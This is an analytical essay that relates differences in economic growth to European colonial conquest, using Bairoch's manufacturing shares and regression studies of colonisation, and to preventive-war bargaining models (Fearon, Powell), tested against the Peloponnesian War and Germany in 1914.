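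Hoffman and Sharman are partly describing different periods and places. Sharman's argument covers about 1450 to 1750. Hoffman counts up to 1914, when, as he says in History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Europeans had conquered 84 per cent of the globe. That figure includes Europe itself, about 8 per cent of the land, and former colonies that had become independent, such as the United States. In 1800 the share was about 35 per cent. Leaving out Europe itself, about 27 percentage points of the total came before 1800 and 49 came afterwards. By area, then, Guillaume Daudin is wrong to hold, in a review of Hoffman's book, that the conquest largely happened before the Industrial Revolution (Daudin, 2016).

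### The industrial growth gap

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how the world's manufacturing was divided from 1750 onwards. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook page, gives these shares, in per cent:

| Year | All of Europe | United Kingdom | China | India and Pakistan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 23.2 | 1.9 | 32.8 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| 1800 | 28.1 | 4.3 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 3.5 |
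| 1860 | 53.2 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 1880 | 61.3 | 22.9 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1900 | 62.0 | 18.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Bairoch's figures for industrial output per head, which Macmillan also prints, give a rough estimate of the growth gap between Britain and China. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, Britain rose from 16 to 64 between 1800 and 1860, or 2.3 per cent a year, while China fell from 6 to 4, or about 0.7 per cent a year. The gap was about 3 percentage points a year over those 60 years. Output per head had been similar in 1750, at 10 in Britain and 8 in China, but by 1913 it was 115 in Britain and 3 in China. The Chinese and Indian figures are small whole numbers based on thin records, so only the broad picture is reliable.

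Britain's share of total world output rose much less, from about 5 per cent in 1820 to about 9 per cent in 1870, according to estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. He estimated that China still produced about a third of world output in 1820, about six times as much as Britain.

The growth gap of 3 points coincided with a rise in European control from 35 to 84 per cent of the world's land, but causation may have run in both directions. The East India Company ruled large parts of India from the 1760s, and India's industrial output per head fell from 7 to 2 between 1750 and 1913, mostly under British rule. Britain set the terms on which its cotton goods entered India. To the extent that conquest helped cause the growth gap, the gap can't explain the conquest.

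### The First Opium War, 1839 to 1842

Britain's dealings with China come close to a test of opportunism, because the British wanted much the same thing for half a century and only later had the means to take it. In 1793 an embassy under George Macartney asked the Chinese emperor for more trading ports and a permanent envoy, and the emperor refused. Britain bought more and more Chinese tea and paid for it largely with Indian opium, which was illegal in China. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu seized about 20,000 chests of opium at Canton and destroyed them, and the British government sent a fleet to demand compensation.

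British sailing warships could already beat Chinese ones on the open sea, but they couldn't easily fight their way up a river against wind and current. A fleet that stayed off the coast could do little harm to a large land empire that fed itself. The *Nemesis*, an iron East India Company steamship, arrived at the end of 1840. It could work in water too shallow for large warships, and it could tow sailing ships into position. In January 1841 it helped wreck a squadron of war junks near Canton. In the summer of 1842 steamers brought a British fleet up the Yangzi to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. The canal carried grain from the south to Beijing, and once the British had blocked it, the emperor's government agreed to terms. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars.

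Chinese manufacturing output was probably still larger than Britain's at the time, since Bairoch estimates that Britain caught up only around 1860. But almost none of what China made was useful against steamships. Most of its output went to supporting a huge population, which left little to spend on modern weapons. China's army was also poorly paid and scattered, which contributed greatly to the defeat, and a better-run Chinese state might have held out longer.

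The British government chose to fight the First Opium War, though a House of Commons motion against its handling of China failed by only nine votes in April 1840. British merchants wanted compensation and wider access to the Chinese market, and the government judged that it could get both at little expense. Fear of China's future strength played no visible part in the decision. Britain did not try to rule China after winning, because open ports and low tariffs gave its traders most of what they wanted, and governing several hundred million people would have been ruinously expensive. The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844 without fighting.

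### The partition of Africa

Europeans had traded on the African coast since the fifteenth century, but as late as the 1870s they controlled only about a tenth of the continent. By 1914 they held all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. Britain had been growing much faster than African societies for at least two generations before the rush for territory began, so the growth gap alone can't explain why the rush began when it did.

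Disease had kept Europeans out of the African interior. When a British expedition steamed up the Niger in 1841, about a third of the Europeans on board died, mostly of malaria. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the same river and had his crew take quinine every day, before anyone fell ill. None of the Europeans died. Quinine came from the bark of an Andean tree. Britain and the Netherlands began growing the trees in Asia in the 1850s and 1860s, which made the drug cheap enough to issue to whole armies. Steamers could then supply those armies along the rivers.

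Weapons changed in the same decades. From the 1860s European infantry had breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could fire lying down and several times faster than before. The Maxim gun, invented in 1884, fired about 600 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in the Sudan in 1898, an army under Herbert Kitchener killed some 11,000 of its opponents and lost 48 men. More than half of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, so Sharman's point about local manpower still held at the height of European superiority.

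These inventions made Africa cheap to conquer, but competition explains why so many governments moved within about twenty years. France pushed inland from Senegal, King Leopold II of Belgium hired agents to sign treaties along the Congo, and Germany claimed four territories in 1884 and 1885. At the Berlin conference of those years, the powers agreed that a state claiming new land on the African coast must notify the others and exercise real authority there. Britain had been content to trade with much of Africa without ruling it, but now a territory it left alone might end up behind another country's tariffs. This is close to the numerical example above, in which a small yearly chance of losing the prize is enough to make a state attack sooner.

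The conquering states were careful with each other. In 1898 British and French forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and both governments talked of war. Both had been willing to fight Africans for land, but France withdrew rather than fight a peer with a stronger navy.

Ethiopia is the clearest sign that the difficulty of conquest mattered. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery from European dealers, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 routed an Italian force of some 17,000 at Adwa. Italy made peace and recognised Ethiopian independence. It invaded again in 1935, using aircraft and poison gas, but held the country for only five years.

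### Which countries fell, and when

Single cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so a broad sample is more useful. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 present-day countries with about 95 per cent of the population outside Europe. It classifies 92 of them as colonised by western European powers at some time between 1463 and 1937. Those powers never colonised the other 19, which include China, Japan, Iran, Turkey and Thailand.

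The study uses one set of regressions to estimate how various conditions changed a country's odds of being colonised (logit regressions, which suit yes-or-no outcomes). A second set, limited to colonised countries, estimates how the same conditions changed the date of colonisation. Ertan and colleagues measure each society's strength before Europeans arrived by the length of time since its people took up farming, its history of organised states up to 1500, and an index of the technologies it had in 1500, such as writing, ploughs and firearms. They also include distance over land, latitude, an index of how well the climate suits malaria, and the sailing distance from Camaret-sur-Mer, a port on the western tip of France, by the routes used before the Suez and Panama canals.

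Societies with a longer history of farming or states, or with better technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies, and those that did were colonised later. The same was true of societies farther from Europe by sea or farther from the equator. A kilometre over land deterred colonisers 11 to 16 times as much as a kilometre by sea. Malaria made no clear difference to whether Europeans colonised a country, but it made them come significantly later, which fits the history of quinine in Africa. Together, these conditions account for a little over half of the variation in who became a colony and a little under half of the variation in when.

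The results held when Ertan and colleagues dropped the former Soviet republics or the countries of the Levant, and when they changed how they classified Ethiopia and Taiwan. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), keeps the main finding about farming, states and technology. *Land productivity and colonization* (2022), a later study of 136 countries, found that land productivity also helps to explain when colonisation happened and how long it lasted.

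These findings are consistent with opportunistic conquest, in which states take weak and nearby territory first. However, the 92 colonies represent fewer than 92 separate decisions, because Spain took most of Latin America in a single campaign of expansion and European diplomats drew many of Africa's borders in a single generation. Much of the link between early strength and the timing of colonisation also comes from the contrast between the Americas, which had less advanced technology and were colonised early, and everywhere else. Among the colonised countries of Asia and Africa alone, the three measures of early strength explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in dates. The data also count only colonies of overseas western European powers, so Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are classed as never colonised even though Russia conquered them in the nineteenth century.

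The regressions include measures of how advanced the target societies were in 1500 and how hard they were to reach, but no growth rates. The results therefore support the view that Europeans targeted societies that were already far behind, but they don't show whether faster European growth made conquest more likely in one decade than in another.

### A growth model that includes conquest

A model can at least separate growth from conquest, because its builders can switch conquest off. Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur's model of early farming societies, discussed earlier, covered only identical rivals once the land was full. *Conflict in Unified Growth Theory* (Le Fur and Wasmer, 2023) lets one country get ahead.

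In this model, two countries share a fixed amount of land. Each generation divides its income among consumption, raising children, educating them, and arms. As in the earlier model, military capability determines each country's share of the land, but arms spending now counts twice as much towards that capability as population. Technology improves faster in a larger or better educated population. At first it improves so slowly that schooling isn't worth the expense, and parents use extra income to have more children. Once progress is fast enough, parents have fewer children and educate them, and income per head starts to rise quickly.

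Le Fur and Wasmer start with identical countries and give one of them a single 7.5 per cent improvement in technology. The extra income lets it build up its arms and population slightly faster, so it gains some land, which raises its income further. It also begins sustained growth first. At the widest point, its income per head is 22 times its neighbour's. When they fix the land shares so that no country can conquer another, the same improvement produces a gap of only 3.9 times. Most of the peak gap in this model therefore results from conquest.

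In the model, the losing country eventually recovers. Because it has lost land, it benefits more from having additional soldiers, so its people have many more children and spend less on educating them. The larger population restores its military strength and speeds up its technical progress. In the long run the land is divided equally again, but the country that led early stays 5.4 times as rich per head, and its neighbour has three times as many people. The gap between Britain and India followed a similar pattern. Britain's income per head was 14 times India's in 1973 and 5.6 times in 2018. However, Le Fur and Wasmer don't claim to have fitted the model to the data, and England and India were far from identical in 1600.

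If the first improvement is larger or comes earlier, the neighbour never starts to recover. With a 20 per cent improvement ten generations earlier, the advantaged country takes land so quickly that its neighbour lacks the resources to raise more children or buy more arms, and the neighbour's population shrinks until it disappears. In 2,500 simulations that vary the size and date of the improvement, a sharp boundary separates the cases that end in equal shares from those that end in total takeover.

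The model has no wars, only land shares that shift a little every generation, so nobody chooses between attacking now and attacking later. It also has no third country competing for the land. And the weaker side recovers only because population matters in battle. When Le Fur and Wasmer raise the return on arms spending relative to population, total takeover becomes more likely. That is worrying for the industrial period, when machines mattered more and more, as at Omdurman.

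### European peers and Meiji Japan

Britain did not attack its neighbours in the mid-nineteenth century, which suggests that a growth gap is not enough to produce conquest. In 1860 it had 19.9 per cent of the world's manufacturing, slightly more than France, Russia and Germany combined, and its industrial output per head was more than three times that of France. Its lead was also visibly temporary, since continental firms were buying British machines and hiring British engineers. The 1850s were therefore as good a time as any for Britain to use its strength against its peers. Between 1860 and 1913 Germany's industrial output per head grew by 3.3 per cent a year and Britain's by 1.1 per cent.

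Britain took no land from any of the great powers in Europe in those years. It did fight Russia from 1854 to 1856, mainly in the Crimea and alongside France, to protect the Ottoman Empire. The allies captured Sevastopol, handed it back, and settled for limits on Russian forces in the Black Sea. One reason for this restraint is that Britain's strength lay in ships and factories, while conquering a continental state would have taken a large army. Other states would also have joined the victim's side. Britain could already trade with these countries, so conquest would have added little. A peer could also produce its own rifles and railways within a few years, unlike most of the places Britain conquered. The United States passed Britain in manufacturing by 1900 without a war between them.

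Japan became a peer of this kind from a much weaker starting point. In 1853 an American squadron that included steamships entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded trade. Japanese officials knew how Britain had used steamships against China, and by 1858 they had signed treaties that fixed low tariffs and put foreigners outside Japanese law. British ships bombarded Kagoshima, in the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and an international squadron destroyed the forts at Shimonoseki, in the Choshu domain, in 1864. In response, both domains bought Western guns. In 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogun in the name of the emperor Meiji. The new government abolished the domains, introduced conscription, sent students abroad and paid foreign engineers to teach at home. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its legal privileges in Japan. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

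The Japanese achieved this without gaining on Europe in total manufacturing. Japan's share of the world total was 2.6 per cent in 1860 and 2.4 per cent in both 1880 and 1900. Its share had stopped falling while China's halved, and the government concentrated the country's resources on what would make it hard to conquer.

Copying Western arms did not guarantee safety. Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805, built a European-style army and state cotton mills, but the European powers forced him to cut the army down in 1841. His successors borrowed heavily from European banks and went bankrupt in 1876, and Britain occupied the country in 1882. Sharman argues that states which imitated European methods often became easier to conquer, while opponents who fought irregular wars gave the invaders far more trouble. Japan also had advantages that its reformers didn't create. It was very far from Europe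 and well north of the tropics, and it had an old, well-organised state. Ertan and colleagues' regressions would give such a country a low chance of becoming a colony even without a Meiji government, so the reforms probably deserve only some of the credit for its independence.

Once Japan was secure, it behaved much as the Europeans had. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, after fighting two wars to keep China and then Russia from controlling Korea.

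## Why a slower-growing state might attack first

In the colonial wars the faster-growing side usually attacked, because it could win easily and had much to gain. A state in relative decline has a less obvious reason to start a war. It may worry about its rival's growth, but war is destructive, and a rival that is still weak has good reason to offer favorable terms. A theory of preventive war has to explain why those terms don't prevent war.

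### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two equally strong states dispute a province worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war over it, whoever wins. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If one state is stronger and would win four times out of five, it can expect 70 from fighting and its opponent 10, so a peaceful division must give the stronger side between 70 and 90. In both cases the range of acceptable divisions is 20 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

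The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used this point against most of the usual explanations of war. The absence of a world government, for example, explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why an attack that costs both sides would be its best choice. Fearon thought two explanations mattered most for states that weigh the costs sensibly. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, while Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without giving away its plans.

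The other explanation is the commitment problem, which a growth gap can create even if neither side has any secrets.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. In 1914, for example, Germany and Austria feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Writers on preventive war often assume instead that the declining state expects its rival to attack later. Fearon pointed out that a later war would be damaging too, so the rival should still prefer to bargain.

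### When no bargain can hold

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power must be to make every peaceful agreement fail. Both states in his analysis know everything relevant, including how their strength will change, so they never fight because of a misjudgment.

Two states bargain every year over a stake that yields 1 a year forever, and the winner of a war takes all of it permanently. The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p*, and from next year on with a higher probability *p*′. Both states value next year's stake at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. The stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), or about 33 years of the stake when δ is 0.97. A war costs the rising state *c*_R and the declining state *c*_D, measured in years of the stake.

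If the declining state fights this year, it can expect

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_D

If it keeps the peace, the best it can get this year is the entire stake, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rising state can secure p′/(1 − δ) − c_R for itself by fighting, so it would break any agreement that left it with less. The most the declining state can count on after this year is therefore the rest of the stream:

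(1 − p′)/(1 − δ) + c_R

That sum counts only δ times as much today, because it starts next year. Peace fails if fighting is worth more than the best believable peace:

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_D > 1 + δ[(1 − p′)/(1 − δ) + c_R]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives

δp′ − p > (1 − δ)(c_D + δc_R)

The left side grows with the size of the power shift, and the right side is small if war would do little damage or the states are patient. In this calculation, the declining state already gets the best deal its rival could be trusted to honour, so better diplomacy over the same stake would not prevent this war.

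### How large a gain leads to war

Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' joint output, that they start with equal output, and that δ is 0.97. If the rising state's output grows 25 per cent relative to its rival's in a year, its chance of winning goes from 50 to 55.6 per cent. The declining state then stands to lose 5.6 per cent of the stake every year from next year on, a loss worth 1.8 years of the stake today. The most the rising state can offer for peace this year is the whole stake, which is half a year's stake more than the declining state would expect from fighting. So the declining state attacks if the war would cost the two sides less than about 1.3 years of the stake in total.

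With a gain of 3 per cent, the declining state loses 0.7 per cent of the stake each year, a loss worth about a quarter of one year's stake today. The extra half of this year's stake that it could have more than makes up for that, so it would keep the peace even if fighting caused no losses. At this discount factor, war is possible only if the gain exceeds 6.4 per cent in a single year.

The table shows the highest total cost of war (*c*_D + δ*c*_R) at which the declining state still attacks. Costs are measured in years' worth of the stake.

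| Rising state's relative gain in one year | Its new chance of winning | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.97 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 50.7 per cent | no war | no war | 0.2 |
| 25 per cent | 55.6 per cent | no war | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 per cent | 66.7 per cent | 1.0 | 4.9 | 16 |

A relative gain of 25 per cent in a year is more than three times the gap between Chinese and American growth rates in China's fastest decades. On these figures, ordinary growth gaps don't shift power fast enough within one year to cause a war. If the odds of winning depended on the square of relative output, a small material edge would count for more, but at δ = 0.97 a 3 per cent gain would still fall just short of starting a war.

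The risk of war also depends on who sets the terms in peacetime. Powell's condition assumes that the declining state gets the best deal possible. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands every year and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The declining state then attacks whenever δp′ − p > c_D(1 − δ)². With a 25 per cent gain and δ = 0.97, it attacks unless its own costs of war would exceed about 43 years of the stake. A state that expects its rival to dictate terms is therefore far more likely to attack than one that expects to keep some bargaining power. A gain of 3 per cent still does not lead to war, since δp′ is less than *p*.

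Whether a growth gap could justify a preventive war depends on what is at stake. A war between great powers would cost many centuries of revenue from a border province, so no plausible growth gap would justify fighting over one. If the stake is a country's independence, or who sets the rules of trade and security for a continent, a war might cost only as much as the stake is worth over a few years.

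The model also assumes that the winner keeps the stake for ever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that theories of this kind don't explain how fighting solves the problem that started it. A defeated rival usually survives and can grow again. If victory fixes the division for only ten years, after which the terms are what they would have been without a war, the loss that the declining state avoids in the 25 per cent case shrinks from 1.8 years of the stake to less than 0.5. The state then no longer gains by attacking, even if the war itself does it no harm. Preventive war makes most sense if the attacker can destroy the source of its rival's growth or occupy the country for good.

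### Slow shifts and patient states

A small yearly shift can add up. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a slow but persistent shift can also cause war, although no single year's change would be enough. The condition extends easily. If the rising state's chance of winning reaches *p*ₜ after *t* years, peace can't last if, for some *t*,

δᵗpₜ − p₀ > (1 − δ)(c_D + δᵗc_R)

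Even if the rising state handed over the entire stake every year until then, the declining state would do better by fighting. The condition does not determine when the war starts, and the declining state may well take the concessions for some years before it attacks.

If two states start at parity and one grows 3 percentage points a year faster, the left side never becomes positive at δ = 0.97, however long the gap lasts. At δ = 0.99 it can. If the gap lasts twenty years, for example, the rising state's chance of winning reaches 64 per cent, and peace fails if war costs less than about 2.6 years' worth of the stake.

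A smaller rival can be more worrying than an equal one, because the leader starts out stronger and so has more to lose. Suppose the rising state starts with a quarter of the leader's output and grows 7.5 percentage points a year faster, about China's growth gap in its fastest decades. Its chance of winning a war climbs from 20 to 59 per cent in 24 years. Even at δ = 0.97, no peaceful arrangement can last if war costs less than about 2.7 years' worth of the stake.

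These results are very sensitive to patience. A benefit counts half as much as one today if it is 23 years away at δ = 0.97, or 69 years away at δ = 0.99. Few governments plan that far ahead. Doubt about the forecast has much the same effect as impatience, because a rival's growth may slow before the feared shift happens.

Patience matters so much partly because the calculation treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is small beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell's article mostly assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fixed share *d* of the stake. A perfectly patient state then attacks only if (p′ − p)(1 − d) > d. A 25 per cent gain leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 5 per cent of the stake, and a doubling only if it would destroy less than 14 per cent. Under this assumption, it would never be worth starting a nuclear war to prevent either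 gain.

### Shifts that come from arms programmes

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014), against the standard theory, that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, especially nuclear weapons programmes, and not from economic growth. A government chooses whether to start such a programme and can foresee how its rival will react.

If the rival can see an arms programme and would attack to stop it, starting the programme brings war instead of an advantage. The government therefore doesn't start one, and peace holds because the threat of preventive war is credible. In the table, a programme that doubled a state's strength in one year would provoke an attack if war cost less than 4.9 years of the stake, and a government that knows this should be deterred.

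A state that thinks it can hide its weapons programme may gamble that it can finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, as Debs and Monteiro think the United States did in Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that isn't arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most states that would otherwise have armed, so a larger share of the states that still look suspicious aren't arming.

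This objection is strong as far as the historical record goes. But growth differs from an arms programme in ways that could make war either more or less likely. A threat can persuade a government to cancel a weapon, but hardly to stop its economy from growing, so deterrence works less well against shifts in power that come from growth. On the other hand, growth is slow and mostly visible, which leaves less room for a fatal miscalculation. A growth gap may do more harm indirectly, because a richer state can build up its forces faster once it decides to, which gives its rival less time to detect the decision and respond.

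### What strengthens the preventive motive

Formal models leave out much of what moves a cabinet. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), listed conditions that should make the motive stronger:

- Leaders expect their state to decline quickly.
- They expect to end up far behind, not just slightly.
- They think a war with the rival is likely sooner or later.
- They think they could win now at an acceptable cost.
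- They are willing to take risks.
- Military officers have a strong influence on policy.
- Trouble at home threatens the leaders' own position.

Several of these correspond to terms in Powell's condition. Fast decline and a wide future margin raise the left side, and a victory with few losses lowers the right. Levy emphasises a likely future war, while Fearon disagrees, arguing that a declining state attacks even if it is certain that its rival would never attack it. The historical test is whether leaders who chose preventive war talked about a coming attack or about having to accept a worse peace later. Levy found that belief in an inevitable war was important to Frederick the Great's decision to start the Seven Years' War in 1756, which supports Levy's view in at least that case.

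The need for an easy victory explains why weak states seldom start preventive wars, since they would probably lose now as well as later. Levy adds that the motive also weakens if the declining state is far stronger than its rival, because the threat is too distant to force a decision. In the example of the rival with a quarter of the leader's output, the leader has an incentive to fight at some point during those 24 years, but early on it can wait to see whether the rival keeps growing.

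Levy also draws on psychology experiments that found people will pay more to avoid losing something than to gain the same thing. The models above assume that a state cares only about its average result, but a declining state whose leaders see every concession as a loss may gamble on a war even if conceding would give a better result on average.

Conflict within a state can lead to war in a similar way. In another of Powell's models, the faction that controls a state expects a victorious war to improve its chance of staying in power. The faction can then prefer war to a settlement that would leave the country as a whole better off, because its domestic opponents can't credibly promise it a share of the settlement's gains after it loses office.

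The cost of staying armed can also push a declining state to attack first. If its rival grows 3 points faster and spends a constant share of output on defense, the state must double its own share about every 24 years to match the rival's spending. Powell showed that a state may attack to escape such a burden even if it is sure it could deter the rival for as long as it kept paying. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that an endless arms race with the Soviet Union would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

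### Ways to make peace pay

Levy stresses that war is only one response to decline. A state can look for allies, though he thinks great powers hesitate to rely on them for long. It can also try to revive its economy, but this usually takes too long if the threat is close. He thinks the preventive motive contributes to wars but usually does not cause them alone.

Fearon notes that the rising state may also gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because a smaller shift gives its rival less reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that won territory let its rivals take some as well. Borrowing could also help, because Powell's condition assumes that the rising state can hand over no more than the whole stake this year. In the 25 per cent example, the rising state could remove the motive for war by borrowing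 another 1.3 years' worth of the stake and passing it on to the declining state, but the lenders would have to trust the rising state more than its rival does.

Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, add a less obvious way for a rising state to make preventive conflict less attractive to a declining one. They mainly study trade war, meaning embargoes, sanctions or very high tariffs, although they think the argument also covers military force. The two states bargain over the gains from their trade. Barriers inside the rising state, such as restrictions on foreign firms, shrink the market, and the rising state can remove them whenever it likes. Removing them early would give the declining state more to win from a conflict, so the rising state can keep them until its power has grown.

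Suppose, in the earlier example, that the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 44.4 per cent, and that the barriers shrink the market by a tenth. If the rising state removes them at once, the declining state starts a trade war unless the war would cost it more than 43 times the stake's annual value, as in Fearon's model. If the rising state keeps them for the first year, a trade war gives the declining state an expected half of a market worth 0.9 a year, or 0.45 a year. Peace gives it up to 0.9 this year and 0.444 a year of the full market after that, which is better than fighting even if a trade war would cost it nothing.

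The result relies on the assumption that a trade war would make the barriers permanent. Liu and Wen say it is enough if war makes open trade much less likely later. But victors sometimes force open the markets of defeated countries, as Britain did with five Chinese ports in 1842. If the declining state expected to do this, the barriers would give it another reason to fight.

Liu and Wen apply their model to China and the United States. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, high barriers limited the value of trade between the two countries, and they got on fairly well. Trade then grew very quickly, the balance of power moved towards China, and in 2018 the United States started a trade war. The sequence fits the model, but it is a single case in which several things changed at once. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so the United States no longer needed China as a counterweight,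 and fewer Americans expected China to become a democracy. Liu and Wen represent these changes as lower war costs, which makes it hard to tell how much the barriers contributed.

A declining state can also raise barriers of its own to slow its rival's growth, as the United States has done with export controls on advanced chips. This is closer to what Peter Schram calls hassling, in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to hold back the power shift. In Liu and Wen's model, the barriers reduce the prize but don't change the power shift.

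The broader evidence favours open trade. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Countries that trade more may be friendlier to begin with, so the study used changes in trade caused by advances in air transport relative to shipping, which affected some routes more than others. More trade made military conflict both less likely and less intense. This counts against trade barriers as a general way to prevent armed conflict, but it doesn't rule out Liu and Wen's mechanism for a case like China and the United States, because few of the pairs were going through a large power shift.

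## Wars attributed to fear of a faster-growing rival

Powell's condition implies that a growth gap of 2 or 3 percentage points gives a slower-growing state little reason to attack unless its leaders are very patient. Yet writers have blamed several of history's worst wars on fear of a rival's growth. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled for a book by the political scientist Graham Allison, counts twelve wars among sixteen rivalries between a rising power and a ruling one, but this count doesn't show what the leaders feared. To find out, we need to know how large the growth gap was in each case and whether the people who chose war said they feared it. We also need to know whether they feared growth itself or the rival's arms and allies, and what else could explain the war.

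### Athens and Sparta, 431 BC

Athens ruled an empire of islands and coastal cities, and Sparta led a league of land powers in southern Greece. They had ended an earlier war with a thirty-year truce in 445 BC, but in 432 the Spartan assembly voted that Athens had broken it. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation), attributed the vote to fear that Athens would become too powerful, since most of Greece was already subject to it. He had not heard the Spartans deliberate, but he could talk to both sides during his later twenty-year exile.

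Thucydides' figures don't suggest rapid growth. Athens' allies paid 460 talents of silver a year when the alliance began in 478 BC and about 600 in 431, an increase of 0.6 per cent a year. Meanwhile the Athenian treasury had shrunk from a peak of 9,700 talents to 6,000, because the city had spent heavily on the Parthenon, other buildings and a campaign against Potidaea, an ally in revolt. Tribute is a poor measure of output, and nobody knows the output of Athens or Sparta. But economic growth across the Greek world was probably a fraction of 1 per cent a year, so the gap in growth between any two cities must have been hard to notice.

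The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued in 1991 that Athenian power was not growing at all before the Peloponnesian War, according to Defense Priorities' *War is a choice, not a trap* (2022). The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016) cites the historian Donald Kagan for much the same view. Kagan thought that Athenian power did not grow between 445 and 435 BC, and that any increase came afterwards, when Athens made a defensive alliance with Corcyra (modern Corfu). Corcyra had about 120 warships and Athens about 300, so the alliance could enlarge the Athenian side's fleet by two-fifths. Sparta's ally Corinth was at war with Corcyra and might otherwise have captured those ships.

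Athens could still have gained on Sparta without growing if Sparta was shrinking. At its peak, Sparta had about 9,000 adult male citizens, who lived off the labour of a much larger population of slaves called helots. By the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC, it could field only 1,300. Ober and Weingast (2016) explain in *The Sparta Game* that citizens had to contribute food to a shared mess, and those who became too poor to contribute lost their citizenship. Their land passed to richer families, and the state admitted few new citizens. Spartan territory also had little economic growth. Sparta's decline weakens Lebow's objection only somewhat, because Spartan landholding became unequal fastest in the late fifth and early fourth centuries, mostly after the war had begun.

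In Thucydides' version of the debate at Sparta, the Spartan official Sthenelaidas urged the assembly not to let Athens become greater, and also appealed to Sparta's honour and its duty to its allies. King Archidamus argued for delay. The Strategy Bridge adds that Sparta sent at least four embassies to Athens to prevent the war, and cites Lebow's view that the Spartans expected to invade, win a single battle and go home. That expectation is compatible with a preventive motive, since a state that fears a rival's growth has most reason to attack while it still expects to win.

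Sparta's peace terms are harder to reconcile with fear of Athens's growth. In *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, Misenheimer (2019) points out that Sparta offered to keep the peace if Athens lifted its ban on trade by Megara, a Spartan ally. That bargain would have done almost nothing to limit Athens's long-run growth, but it might have done a good deal to help Sparta keep its allies. Corinth had already threatened to look for another protector if Sparta did nothing.

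Fear of a helot revolt may also help explain the war. Helots may have outnumbered the Spartans by ten to one, and they had risen after an earthquake in 464 BC. Athens sent soldiers to help put down the revolt, but the Spartans soon sent them home, apparently afraid that men from a democracy would encourage the rebels. In Washington Monthly (2016), Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins argue that the Spartans fought for their standing as leaders of Greece, not for security. They also say that Thucydides never called the war inevitable and wrote only that the Spartans felt pressed to fight. On this evidence, fear of Athens contributed to the war, but the Spartans feared the Athenian alliance system rather than a growth rate.

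### Germany and Russia, 1914

Germany in 1914 is the most popular modern example of a preventive war, but its growth gap with Russia was tiny. The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI* reports that Russia's population and average income were growing about as fast as Germany's. The economic historian Paul Gregory estimated that Russian national income grew by about 3.25 per cent a year from 1885 to 1913, against roughly 3 per cent for Germany. At those rates, Russia's output would have risen by 6 per cent relative to Germany's in 24 years. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) nevertheless lists Germany and Russia from 1890 to 1914 as a power shift, which requires a relative change in output of at least 20 per cent over about a decade. Russian income rose and fell with the harvest, so estimates of its growth depend heavily on the years chosen.

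France had a much better reason to worry about growth. Its economy was about the same size as Germany's in 1870, but by 1913 Germany's was 64 per cent larger. Income per head grew at about the same rate in both countries, but the German population grew by 1.2 per cent a year and the French by 0.2. If growth gaps of this size led declining states to attack, France should have attacked first, probably in the 1870s or 1880s. Instead, it allied with Russia in the 1890s.

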